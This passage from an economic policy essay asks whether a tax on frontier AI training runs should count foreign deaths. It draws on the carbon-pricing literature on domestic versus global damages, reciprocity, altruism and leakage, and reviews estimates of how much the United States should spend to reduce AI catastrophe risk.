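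### The case for counting only domestic deaths

The main argument for a domestic charge is that a government should count benefits to the people who bear the cost. Gayer and Viscusi describe this as standard practice in US agencies. They explain it with the example of water pollution that flows from one state into another. Suppose a state could clean up a river for $100 million, and the cleanup would be worth $60 million to its own residents and $90 million to people downstream. The state would refuse if it counted only the benefits to its residents. If the federal government paid 60 percent of the bill, the state would go ahead, because it would spend $40 million and its residents would gain $60 million. No world government offers the United States such a grant for cutting carbon emissions, so Gayer and Viscusi conclude that a standard analysis would leave out the benefits to foreigners.

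This reasoning treats clean water as a favor from the upstream state to its neighbors. If the people downstream have a right to clean water, the state owes them a cleanup or compensation, and their $90 million counts from the start. Applied to AI, the grant model implies that Kenyans should pay Americans not to add to the risk that Kenyans die. The argument therefore depends on the model's assumption that developers start with a right to impose the risk.

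A second argument is that US statutes are about the nation. Congress wrote the Clean Air Act to protect "the Nation's air resources" and the health of "its population". When it considered foreign victims of American air pollution, it let their governments appear at hearings, but only if their countries gave the United States essentially the same rights. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, researchers estimated the public's loss of welfare by studying US citizens, without asking whether Canadians or Japanese had also suffered.

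Gayer and Viscusi also cite the asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), but it gives them limited support. The judges held that the Canadian companies and workers who objected had no right to bring the challenge, because their interests lay outside those the statute protects or regulates. They also found it rational for EPA to read the statute as allowing it to ignore foreign effects, but they did not hold that counting those effects would have been illegal. They deferred to the agency's reading of the law, a practice the Supreme Court largely ended in 2024.

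The effects in question were lost sales and jobs in Canadian mining, not deaths. EPA expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting. Counting the Canadian losses would have made the ban look less worthwhile.

The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Comments on the Consideration of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which five environmental groups also signed, reads the statutes as favoring global values. Congress included effects on climate in its definition of the welfare that the Clean Air Act protects, and in 1970 a senator put into the record a report warning that air pollution "may produce global changes in temperature". The National Environmental Policy Act also directs agencies to recognize the "worldwide and long-range character of environmental problems".

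Gayer and Viscusi answer that the act's international provisions concern American support for joint efforts with other countries, and that its stated objective is to serve "present and future generations of Americans". Rowell advises agencies to check their authority under each statute. This is sensible because Congress wrote these laws at different times and for different purposes.

The third argument is about consent. Mannix and Dudley (2014), in *Public Interest Comment on The Interagency Technical Support Document*, objected that an agency using a global value for unilateral rules acts against the interests of US citizens while presenting itself as an agent of foreign countries. They argued that US officials were claiming to represent foreigners better than their own governments did, since those governments had declined to limit their emissions to a comparable extent, and that the officials'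 authority came from "the non-consent of the non-governed". Gayer and Viscusi make the milder point that such policies need the political support of the citizens who pay for them.

Most countries have no frontier AI developer to tax, so their failure to tax one is little evidence of how much their people mind the risk. Inaction on carbon is stronger evidence, because every country emits carbon dioxide. Foreigners also have not consented to the AI risk, and they cannot vote out the government that allows it. Anyone who thinks the tax needs Americans' consent, but that the risk does not need foreigners' consent, has to explain why.

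### The case for counting everyone

Economists favor corrective taxes because a correctly set tax stops activities that do more harm than good and lets others continue. The tax has to include all the harm to do this. In the two-country example, a run causes expected harm of $1 billion at home and, at income-adjusted values, $1.8 billion abroad. If the run would earn its developer $2 billion before tax, the developer goes ahead under the domestic charge of $1 billion. The home country gains $1 billion, the other country loses $1.8 billion, and the world is $800 million worse off. The global charge of $2.8 billion would stop the run.

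Gayer and Viscusi accept that a globally efficient policy would include the full cost of emissions. But supporters of a global charge on AI risk, like those in the carbon debate, still need to explain why the home country should put the world's total ahead of its own.

Those who would count foreign deaths can argue that endangering people differs from declining to help them. Most people think a man may spend his money on his own children rather than on a hospital abroad, but few think he may save money by dumping poison into a river that supplies a foreign town. Gayer and Viscusi observe that people spend far more on themselves than on charity, and infer that altruism could justify giving foreigners only partial weight. But charitable giving shows how much people will do to help strangers, not how much danger they may impose on strangers for profit.

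The US government is inconsistent in how it weighs foreign deaths. Rowell calculates that EPA's usual methods value saving ten lives in Buffalo, New York, at $87 million and saving ten lives just across the Canadian border at nothing, although American air pollution kills Canadians every year. But in military operations, US forces give risks to foreign civilians at least as much priority as risks to their own personnel. It is hard to see why a government should take more care over foreign civilians in war than over those exposed to its country's air pollution.

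A supporter of the domestic charge might reply that a government owes foreigners less than the company does, because it only permits the training run and doesn't conduct it. But the company pays the tax, so the charge should reflect what the company is doing. A more persuasive argument is that countries routinely expose one another to small risks, through aircraft, ships and epidemics, and that all of them gain by tolerating this. Such tolerance seems fair when the risks are mutual. But frontier AI development takes place in only a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, so most of the world's people bear the risk without imposing a similar one on anyone else.

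International law also requires states not to harm other countries. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled on fumes that had drifted from a smelter in Canada into the United States. It held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury from fumes in another state. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. It found that customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that this covers global problems as well as pollution crossing a single border. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, states owe this duty to the international community as a whole.

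The court's opinion concerns greenhouse gases, but parts of its reasoning would fit an AI catastrophe. Whether an activity creates a risk of significant harm depends on the probability and severity of the harm considered together, so a harm as severe as extinction could qualify even at a low probability. States must also consider the combined effect of activities that are insignificant on their own, as a single training run might be. The court expects states to assess risks and, where appropriate, to notify and consult other countries. A government that had already estimated the deaths abroad could do this more easily.

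The opinion does not, however, require a global charge. The duty is one of due diligence, meaning a state must use the means reasonably available to it but does not break the law merely because harm occurs. The court also declined to treat the "polluter pays" principle, under which polluters bear the cost of their pollution, as part of the applicable law. A country could meet such a duty with strict safety rules and no tax, and the court's reasoning does not require giving a foreign death a weight of 1.

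Extending the duty to deaths from AI would take a further legal step. The court's *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 might help, because it forbids states from knowingly allowing their territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States" and is not limited to the environment. It is uncertain how much any of this would constrain the United States. Bloomsbury Professional's *The ICJ's Landmark Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* leaves open how the climate duties apply to the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, and US courts follow an act of Congress over customary international law when the two conflict. The legal duty is a good argument for giving foreign deaths some weight, but a much weaker one for giving them full weight.

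### Foreign gains and foreign costs

A government that counts foreign deaths also has to count the other effects on foreigners. Gayer and Viscusi object to the global SCC on this ground, arguing that an analysis that includes benefits worldwide should also include costs worldwide. Counting foreign costs can weaken the case for a safety measure. In the asbestos case, for example, the Canadian miners' lost income was a foreign cost of the ban. Conversely, the Institute for Policy Integrity argues that an agency that counts a rule's costs worldwide cannot consistently count only its domestic benefits.

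An analyst setting an AI tax should add only the effects that nobody pays the developer for. When a hospital in Nairobi buys an AI service, its payment is already part of the developer's revenue. But if the same model leads to a medical discovery that the hospital can use for free, the developer earns nothing from that benefit, so the charge should be lower. Slowing AI development would deprive foreigners of some of these free benefits. The analyst can subtract the benefits from the charge or count their loss as a harm caused by the tax, but doing both would count them twice.

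The two-country example shows how much this can matter. The added gains and losses are invented, and the deaths are valued at income-adjusted rates.

| Unpaid effects counted | Net harm at home | Net harm abroad | Global charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | $1 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Deaths, less medical gains of $0.3 billion at home and $1.5 billion abroad | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion | $1 billion |
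| Deaths, less medical gains of $0.3 billion at home, plus losses from AI-assisted fraud of $0.5 billion abroad | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $3 billion |

An analyst who counted deaths everywhere but other effects only at home would set the charge at $2.5 billion in both of the last two cases. The correct charge is $1 billion when foreigners gain from the run and $3 billion when they lose from it. A global charge can also be lower than a domestic one. If the medical gains abroad were worth $2 billion, the global charge would be $500 million and the domestic charge $700 million.

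The analyst has to apply the same tests to gains as to risks. If a rival would have made the discovery six months later, the run brings foreigners only six months of benefit. Any lives the discovery saves abroad have to be valued at the same rate as the lives the run puts at risk there. The symmetry objection is therefore correct, but it is an argument for counting gains as well as risks and gives no reason to deny foreigners standing.

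### When Congress sets the rate

Rowell warned that rules based on a global social cost of carbon were open to challenge where agencies had not checked that their statutes allowed its use. A tax law that specified whose deaths to count would remove that problem. Gayer and Viscusi list a change in statutory guidance as one thing that could help resolve the conflict. Mannix and Dudley accept that global benefits might justify domestic action "with proper Congressional authorization", but only within an international framework in which other countries also act.

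A vote in Congress would also answer most of the objection about consent. Members who supported a global charge would have to defend it to their voters, as they do with foreign aid, which also spends Americans' money to benefit foreigners.

The remaining argument is that benefits should count only for those who bear the cost, and a tax changes who bears it. Complying with a regulation uses up labor and equipment, while paying a tax transfers money to the Treasury, which can use it to cut other taxes. Suppose the run in the two-country example would earn $5 billion instead of $2 billion. The developer would then go ahead whether the charge was $1 billion or $2.8 billion. The higher charge would move another $1.8 billion from the developer to the government, and the home country as a whole would lose nothing as long as the developer did not move abroad. It would gain if foreign shareholders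 bore part of the tax. The people at risk in the other country would receive none of this money unless Congress chose to send it to them.

The home country makes a real sacrifice only on runs that earn more than the domestic charge and less than the global one. By stopping the run that would earn $2 billion, it gives up a net gain of $1 billion and spares the other country $1.8 billion of expected harm. The case for counting that harm is much stronger because the developer's own run creates it. If the harm came from a natural hazard, paying $1 billion to prevent it would be generosity, and Congress could reasonably decline.

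## Reciprocity and altruism as reasons to count foreign deaths in part

A government that denies foreigners standing may still have its own reasons to count some of their deaths. If it restrains its AI developers, other governments may restrain theirs, which would make its own citizens safer. Its citizens may also care whether foreigners live and be willing to pay to protect them. Gayer and Viscusi, who favor domestic values for carbon, think reciprocity and altruism justify giving foreigners partial weight better than the reasons US agencies gave. In 2016, however, they saw no sound empirical basis for choosing the weight. Most of the evidence concerns climate policy. No study appears to have measured a reciprocity or altruism weight for deaths from AI, so the AI figures below are extrapolated from the climate results.

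### Why countries acting alone charge too little

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good, because it benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. Each country therefore has an incentive to free ride and let others pay.

Kotchen (2018), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, studies this problem with a simple model in which each country benefits from its own emissions and suffers from the world's total. A government that cares only about its own people, and takes other countries' emissions as given, prices carbon at its domestic SCC. The world does best if every government uses the global SCC, the sum of all the domestic ones.

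The same reasoning applies to AI. In the two-country example, a run does expected harm of $1 billion at home and $1.8 billion abroad. The two countries' domestic charges add up to $2.8 billion, which is the global charge with income-adjusted values. The uniform charge of $10 billion is higher because it values people in the poorer country more than their own government would. Bargaining between self-interested governments would therefore tend to produce the income-adjusted charge.

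To see why they may fail to reach it, suppose that two equal countries each host one developer. Extra testing by either developer costs its country $1.5 billion and prevents expected deaths worth $1 billion in each country. A country's net gain depends on what both do:

| | The other country tests | The other country does not test |
|---|---|---|
| This country tests | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
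| This country does not test | $1 billion | $0 |

This country is $500 million better off not testing, whatever the other country does. But both would gain if both tested, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

The result can change if the two countries face the same choice every year. Suppose each will test until the other stops. A country that stops gains $500 million in the first year and then loses $500 million in every later year. Under Kotchen's condition for cooperation, testing then pays if the country values a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today.

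Ordinary impatience would not break such a deal, but governments also care less about later rounds if they doubt those rounds will happen. A government that expects the next generation of AI to give whoever is ahead a permanent advantage has little reason to care about later rounds. Kotchen also assumes that every country can see what the others have done. Coal plants are hard to hide, but a foreign inspector may not be able to tell whether a developer tested its model for six months or six days.

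### The break-even condition

Reciprocity raises the charge that a self-interested country would choose. Suppose the country bears share *s* of the worldwide harm, and other countries remove *r* units of risk for each unit it removes. One unit removed at home then removes 1 + *r* units in total, and the country's own people get share *s* of the benefit. Self-interest therefore supports:

**charge = s × (1 + r) × global charge**

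With no foreign response, *r* is zero and the result is the domestic charge. The result equals the global charge when *r* = (1 − *s*) / *s*, which is the harm abroad divided by the harm at home. Kotchen derives the same condition for carbon. These are the responses the United States would need:

| Basis for the US share of harm | US share | Foreign units needed per US unit |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon, high end of the 2010 official range | 23% | 3.3 |
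| Carbon, regional figures in Kotchen's simulation | 11% | 8.4 |
| Carbon, low end of the 2010 official range | 7% | 13.3 |
| AI extinction risk, income-adjusted values | about 25% | about 3 |
| AI extinction risk, uniform value | about 4% | about 23 |

Gayer and Viscusi estimate that reciprocity justifies counting the global benefit of a US carbon cut only if the total benefit to the US is 4.4 to 14.3 times the direct domestic benefit. That total includes the direct benefit, so the foreign response has to supply 3.4 to 13.3 times that amount.

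A weaker response from other countries still supports part of the difference between the domestic and global charges. Kopp and Mignone (2013) showed in *Circumspection, reciprocity, and optimal carbon prices* that a country's best carbon price rises linearly with reciprocity if each further ton avoided brings about the same benefit. If early cuts bring more benefit than later ones, modest reciprocity can bring a country's emissions cuts close to the global optimum. The linear case applies to a small added risk of extinction, since halving the risk halves the expected deaths.

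### Have other countries reciprocated on carbon?

Howard and Schwartz argue in *Think Global* that the United States should use a global SCC because it gains when other countries do the same, and that setting an example is a prudent way to encourage them. They note that US agencies do not count what reciprocal cuts cost the foreign countries that make them. This omission is consistent as long as the purpose is to measure benefits to Americans.

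Trevor Houser and Kate Larsen of the research firm Rhodium Group estimated the response in *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US*. They started from a November 2014 projection of each country's emissions, published just before the United States and China announced their pledges for the Paris climate agreement, and subtracted the emissions each country would have if it kept its pledge. They left out pledges that depended on foreign aid, that they could not quantify, or that were weaker than the projection.

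For every ton the United States pledged to cut by 2030, other countries pledged to cut 6.1 to 6.8 tons. The Trump administration put the domestic damage from a ton emitted in 2030 at $8.52. Counting the foreign cuts as well, each ton the United States cut was worth $60 to $67 to Americans, about the same as the global value of $62. On these figures, a purely self-interested United States should have priced carbon at roughly the global rate.

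Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, later found a lower ratio for the same pledges. They used a different projection and counted only emissions in 2030, instead of adding up the cuts over 15 years. The United States had pledged to cut 1,350 million tons and the rest of the world 5,256 million, a ratio of 3.9. The paper also gives ratios for the pledges that countries updated in 2020 and 2021, and for promises to reach net zero emissions around mid-century. The last column below applies the formula with a US share of 14 percent (the $8.52 divided by the $62).

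| Pledges | Foreign tons per US ton | Self-interested price, as a share of the global price |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pledges, total to 2030 (Rhodium Group) | 6.1–6.8 | 98–108% |
| Initial pledges, year 2030 (Houser and colleagues) | 3.9 | 68% |
| Updated pledges, year 2030 | 2.5–3.0 | 48–55% |
| Net zero pledges, year 2050 | 7.0–10.8 | 111–163% |

These ratios compare pledges, and the method does not show that the US pledge caused the others. Houser and colleagues say the estimates "cannot be considered causal". The method credits the United States with every ton that other countries pledged, but it would give any other country the same credit. The other developed countries together pledged 1,571 million tons, so by the same arithmetic each ton they pledged drew 3.2 tons from the rest of the world. The two claims cannot both be fully true, because they count many of the same tons.

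The ratio also rises when the United States does less. If it had pledged half as much and other countries had kept their pledges, the ratio would have doubled to 7.8. A tax authority needs to know how much more other countries would cut in response to one more unit of US effort, and an average ratio like this one may be far from that amount.

The history of climate negotiations gives better evidence of real reciprocity, because it shows that the United States and China, the two largest emitters, each cared about what the other would do. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that did not also bind developing countries. In November 2014, after nine months of negotiation, the United States and China announced their pledges together and said they hoped to inspire others. By the opening of the Paris conference a year later, 151 countries had announced pledges.

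The second round of pledges is harder to interpret. According to the R Street Institute's *Are other countries reciprocating U.S. climate promises?*, China, Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan raised their commitments in response to President Biden's plan. Canada and Japan announced their new targets on the same day as the United States, in April 2021. But China and the European Union had already raised theirs while Donald Trump was president and the United States was leaving the agreement. No other country followed when the United States left in November 2020. Other governments evidently had their own reasons to cut emissions, so the true response to US effort is probably positive but well below the pledge ratios.

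Gayer and Viscusi doubt that changing the number in a cost-benefit analysis would prompt any response from foreign governments. Those governments would have to know about the US commitment and build it into their own policies, probably through a treaty. They might also exploit US cuts by relaxing their own efforts, which would make *r* negative.

Howard and Schwartz describe a case that supports the first doubt. In 2015 the US Forest Service considered whether to allow new coal mining on public land in Colorado. Its draft analysis found the mining acceptable if only damage to Americans counted, but not if global damage did, and the agency proposed to go ahead. A year later it replaced the domestic figures with global ones, lowered its estimate of the emissions, and recommended approval again. A foreign government watching for signs of US restraint would have seen the same decision twice.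 A tax is more visible than an agency's accounting, because companies pay it and other governments can compare its rate with their own.

However, a high charge's visibility doesn't ensure that it will last. Australia introduced a carbon tax of about $23 a ton, roughly in line with the global SCC that US agencies were using. Parliament repealed it in July 2014, and some politicians cited the lack of an international trading system as a reason.

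### How much AI risk there is to trade

Other countries can remove only the risk they create. Suppose US developers create share *u* of the world's AI catastrophe risk. If every country removed all of its own risk, the others would remove (1 − *u*) / *u* units for each US unit. By the formula, reciprocity can therefore support a charge of at most *s* / *u* times the global charge. It can support the full global charge only if a country's share of the risk created is no larger than its share of the harm.

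Carbon could pass this test because the United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's greenhouse gases, which falls within the 7 to 23 percent range for its share of the damage. AI almost certainly fails it because frontier development takes place chiefly in the United States and China, although nobody has measured how much of the risk comes from each country. If US developers create half the risk, other countries can remove at most one unit of risk for each unit the United States removes. Reciprocity could then double the domestic charge, to about 50 percent of the global charge with income-adjusted values, or 8 percent with a uniform value.

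This ceiling is an average over all cuts, so a small first cut by the United States might still prompt a larger one from China. The benefit could also exceed the ceiling if developers skip tests because they fear losing to a rival. A joint slowdown would then reduce the number of runs and also make the remaining ones safer.

China has about 17 percent of the world's people and a similar share of its output. With income-adjusted values, the United States bears about 25 percent of the harm from extinction and China about 17 percent. If each government counted both countries' deaths, both would charge about 42 percent of the global rate. If they instead agreed to match each other's cuts unit for unit, they would disagree about the rate. By the formula, the United States would want 50 percent of the global charge and China 34 percent, because the country that bears more of the harm gains more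 from each cut the other makes.

The two governments have not come close to such a deal. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which restricts one use of AI but not its development. In July 2025 the White House published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later China's premier proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation. Neither announcement required any developer to limit training. For now, a US tax authority would have little reason to assume *r* is much above zero.

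*r* could also be negative. When one country taxes an activity, some of it may move abroad or grow there, which is called leakage. For carbon pricing, leakage estimates are commonly 5 to 25 percent of the home country's cut in emissions. If a quarter of the risk that a US tax removed reappeared abroad, *r* would be −0.25 and the self-interested charge would fall by a quarter. AI leakage could be worse if developers in China sped up because they saw a chance to take the lead. At *r* = −1 the tax would protect nobody, and below that it would endanger Americans, for instance by moving training to a country with weaker safety rules.

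Leakage lowers the global and domestic charges by the same proportion, because a run that moves abroad threatens the same people. It is therefore a reason to lower the tax, but not to leave foreigners out. The added probability in the charge formula already allows for similar models that rivals would train anyway, so officials should not count those runs again in *r*.

Congress could reduce leakage by taxing every model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. If Congress gave credit for taxes paid abroad, foreign governments would have a reason to impose the tax themselves and keep the revenue. This reciprocity through trade would depend on how much foreign developers need American customers.

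Even a bargain between the United States and China would leave out about four fifths of humanity. Most other countries create no frontier AI risk that they could reduce in return. A few, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, have other leverage because their companies are essential to making advanced chips, but Kenya and Bangladesh do not.

Kotchen's work suggests that many countries without AI developers would probably want a charge above the global one. In a simulation with a true global SCC of $40 a ton, 15 countries and regions each chose the single price they would like every country to adopt. Their choices ranged from $13 for Eurasia, a region made up of former Soviet states, to $91 for India. Kotchen (2016), an earlier version of the paper, called this price a country's "strategic SCC". India's is high because it suffers heavily from warming and gains a great deal when others cut their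 emissions. Countries without AI developers would be in a similar position, because they would bear the harm but little of the cost of the charge, apart from later or more expensive AI services.

The price in the simulation also depended on who had a veto. It was $45 under majority voting and $51 when votes were weighted by population. When every country had to do at least as well as it would without an agreement, the highest possible price was $21. An AI treaty would need the consent of the United States and China, so it would be closer to this last case. Any weight given to Kenyan deaths has to come from something other than Kenya's bargaining power.

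### What citizens would pay to protect foreigners

Rowell and Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, propose that governments should, by default, protect foreign lives according to what their own citizens are willing to pay to protect them. They first looked at how US officials make such choices in regulation, lawsuits and war. According to Masur, in *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives*, they found "a comprehensive picture of a muddle", though Rowell recalls that the two had thought it quite possible that officials had worked out principles others could learn from.

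Under this proposal, foreigners would still have no standing, but Americans' concern for them would count. Dana (2010) argues in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* that consistency requires this. Cost-benefit analysis counts what people will pay for sneakers and large cars, whether or not they ought to want them. Counting Americans' concern for foreigners at zero therefore assumes that they have none, which is probably false.

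Dana tested that assumption with two surveys of an internet panel. In the first, 406 people read that a severe heat wave threatened several thousand residents of an unnamed city, and that a reputable charity had raised most of the money to move them but needed the rest. Each person read about only one city, in the United States, Europe, Africa, Asia or Latin America, and then chose one of seven donation ranges. The four lowest were less than $1, $1 to $10, $10 to $50 and $50 to $100, and the highest was more than $5,000.

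The American city had the highest average, but only its lead over Latin America, 0.77 steps on the seven-step scale, was statistically significant. The second survey asked 274 people about a flood that would destroy a historic city after its residents had left. People again offered similar amounts for the United States and Europe, while the averages for Asia and North Africa were about half a step lower than for the United States. In every version of both surveys, at least 65 percent of people offered $1 or more.

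Dana concludes that Americans value foreign and American lives equally or nearly so, but the evidence is too weak to support a weight near 1. Each version of the survey had about 80 respondents or fewer, so the surveys could easily miss a real difference. Almost 90 percent of the respondents were white. The answers were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay. Dana responds that people exaggerate about equally for American and foreign cities, which would leave the ratio unchanged. This is reasonable unless people feel more pressure to sound generous toward foreigners.

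The wide donation ranges are a bigger problem. The most common choice was $10 to $50 for an American city and $1 to $10 for most of the foreign ones. Dana calculates that people valued an American life at no more than 50 times a foreign one, which assumes they would give $50 to the American city and $1 to the foreign one. If they would give about $10 to each, the two values could be almost the same. The surveys are therefore compatible with weights on foreign lives from about 1/50 to nearly 1.

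Dana cites an estimate, inferred from US foreign aid, that taxpayers value a foreign life at one-eighth of an American one. But aid budgets are a poor guide to concern for foreigners, because voters may expect other donors to pay or fear that corrupt officials will take the money. A 2001 poll also found that Americans overestimated the aid budget by a factor of 20 or more. Private giving and money sent home by migrants came to $95.2 billion for developing countries in 2005, but much of that went to the senders' own relatives.

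Applied to AI, even a small weight matters, because a run that adds 340 expected American deaths adds about 7,900 foreign ones:

| Weight on a foreign death | Where the weight comes from | Charge compared with the domestic charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Lowest weight compatible with Dana's surveys | 1.5 times |
| 1/23 | All foreigners together count as much as all Americans | 2 times |
| 1/8 | Estimate from US foreign aid | 3.9 times |
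| 1 | Foreign and American lives count equally | 24 times |

These weights apply to the American VSL, since they measure what Americans would pay. Applying them to a lower, income-adjusted value would discount foreign lives twice. A weight of one-eighth happens to give a charge about four times the domestic one, almost the same as giving foreign deaths full weight at income-adjusted values.

The second row reflects a well-known weakness of such surveys. People often offer to pay about the same amount to save 1,000 polar bears as to save 100. Dana accepts that surveys may measure concern for a whole category better than concern for each member. A leading estimate from 2000 put the annual US loss from climate change at 0.45 percent of output, including 0.10 percent for damaged towns and landmarks. Dana therefore suggests adding another 0.10 percent for all such places abroad, assuming Americans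 value them at least as much in total as their own. Doing the same for AI deaths would double the domestic charge and give each foreign life a weight of about 1/23. The choice between a weight per person and a weight per group thus changes the charge by a factor of up to 12, and surveys have not settled which to use.

A donation question also has the same flaw as the evidence from charitable giving, because it is about helping strangers, while an AI tax concerns a danger that a company in the respondent's own country creates for profit. A better survey would ask Americans how much more they would pay for AI services to stop American developers from endangering people abroad, and vary the number of people at risk. Respondents might well give higher amounts than they would for a donation.

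Willingness to pay can also reflect prejudice. Respondents offered more for European cities than for Latin American ones in the heat wave survey, and more than for Asian or North African ones in the flood survey. Dana acknowledges that it would be troubling for official analyses to value white European lives above black African ones, but points out that existing practice assigns no value to either. A tax law could use a single average weight for everyone abroad to avoid ranking foreigners. This would depart from a strict reading of Rowell and Wexler's proposal, but it would not change the total for extinction, because every run threatens all foreigners at once.

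### Counting the same life twice

A government can use its citizens' willingness to pay to protect foreigners in place of the foreigners' own willingness to pay, but it should not simply add the two. For the teacher in Toronto, it can count either the $8 she would pay to avoid the risk or the $2 her brother in Detroit would pay to protect her. Adding them to get $10 would count her safety twice, once because she values it and again because her brother wants her to be safe.

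Economists make an exception for paternalistic altruism, which is concern for a particular part of someone's life regardless of what that person thinks of it. The usual example is parents who want their children to eat carrots. If the brother cared about his sister's safety more than about her happiness as she judges it, his $2 would be a separate benefit. A survey would need careful questions to separate the two motives, which Dana leaves to later research. A tax authority that already counts foreigners' own willingness to pay would do better to leave altruism out.

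Double counting can also arise between countries. Dana expects that if the United States, Europe and others all included their citizens' concern for foreigners, the estimated global cost of climate change would rise significantly. But adding up the national totals would count a Canadian's life in Canada's figure and again in the figure of every country whose citizens care about Canadians. Each country could use its own total to set its own tax, but the sum would not be a valid global charge.

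### Whether the weight should be fixed

Masur doubts that any government can settle on one value for foreign lives. Even an agency that cared equally about everyone would get the best results from whichever value did most to get other countries to act. Valuing Chinese and Indian lives at zero might push China and India toward a climate treaty, because they would see that only a treaty could protect their people. Valuing those lives the same as domestic ones might work better as a sign of good faith. The right value would depend on a forecast of how each government would respond, and would change from case to case.

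This is a serious problem for a weight based on reciprocity, since nobody knows *r* for AI. It is less of a problem for a weight based on altruism, because Americans' concern for people in China does not depend on what the Chinese government does next. A government can also separate the two uses of the number by deciding how much foreign deaths matter to its citizens, and then letting its diplomats offer to raise or lower the tax in a negotiation.

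Masur adds that a government may bargain better if it keeps its valuations secret, although other countries would probably take silence to mean that the value was low. A tax authority would find it hard to keep the weight it gives foreign deaths secret, because its tax rate is public and anyone could calculate the weight if it also published the added probability and the death toll.

A law could instead state in advance how the weight will respond to other countries. Denkfabrik R21 (2026), a German think tank, proposes such a rule for the European Union's carbon market, under which the EU would tighten its emissions cap faster or more slowly depending on what a group of major emitters did. The weight in an AI tax could start at a level based on altruism and rise when other countries with frontier developers adopted a similar charge. The tax authority would not need to guess *r*, because the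 higher rate would apply only after the others had acted. The condition would have to refer to something visible, such as a foreign tax rate or an inspection program, since nobody can observe the reduction in risk itself.

Such a rule would still let one government's refusal affect people who had no part in it. If China declined to act, the US charge would stay low, and people in Kenya would remain exposed to risks from both countries. The rule would protect them only through its starting weight.

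## Estimates of AI risk that count only one country's deaths

The leading estimates of how much a government should pay to reduce AI catastrophe risk count only American deaths, so they don't need to value foreign lives. They conclude that the United States should spend far more on safety to protect its own people. Domestic deaths can be enough to justify funding a safety program even when counting only those deaths would lead to the wrong tax rate, so these estimates don't settle whether an AI tax should count foreign deaths too.

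### Jones's estimate for the United States

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Because the $100,000 protects perhaps 40 more years of life, Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years before the risk might arrive, or 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent, though Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

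People should pay the full $100,000 only if the money removes the whole risk, so Jones builds a model that allows for spending that works imperfectly. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, a single catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and earlier safety spending makes it less likely. The person does best by spending until one more dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the added chance of survival helps. This gives:

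**s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth at the US average of $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

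That is a rough lower bound. In the full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the last, and some risk remains no matter how much people spend.

| Assumption | Main value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by one full year of GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
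| VSL | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

At the main values, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When Jones also counted one future generation as large as the present population, the average rose to 18.4 percent.

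The VSL, consumption and output are all US figures, and the model leaves out deaths in Toronto or Nairobi.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the kind of test that US agencies use for safety rules to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They consider only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Their risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance over the next century at 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly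 ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the chance of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to Americans:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death (0.1 points × 5/9, since 5 billion of at most 9 billion people die) | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
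| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | $400 billion |

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, even with deliberately unfavorable inputs. The VSL is the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and the discount rate is the highest recommended by the White House office that reviews regulations. If the package lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the ratio would be over 5. Also using the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate would raise it to over 20. Future generations have little effect on the result, because Americans alive today account for about 80 percent of the years of life saved.

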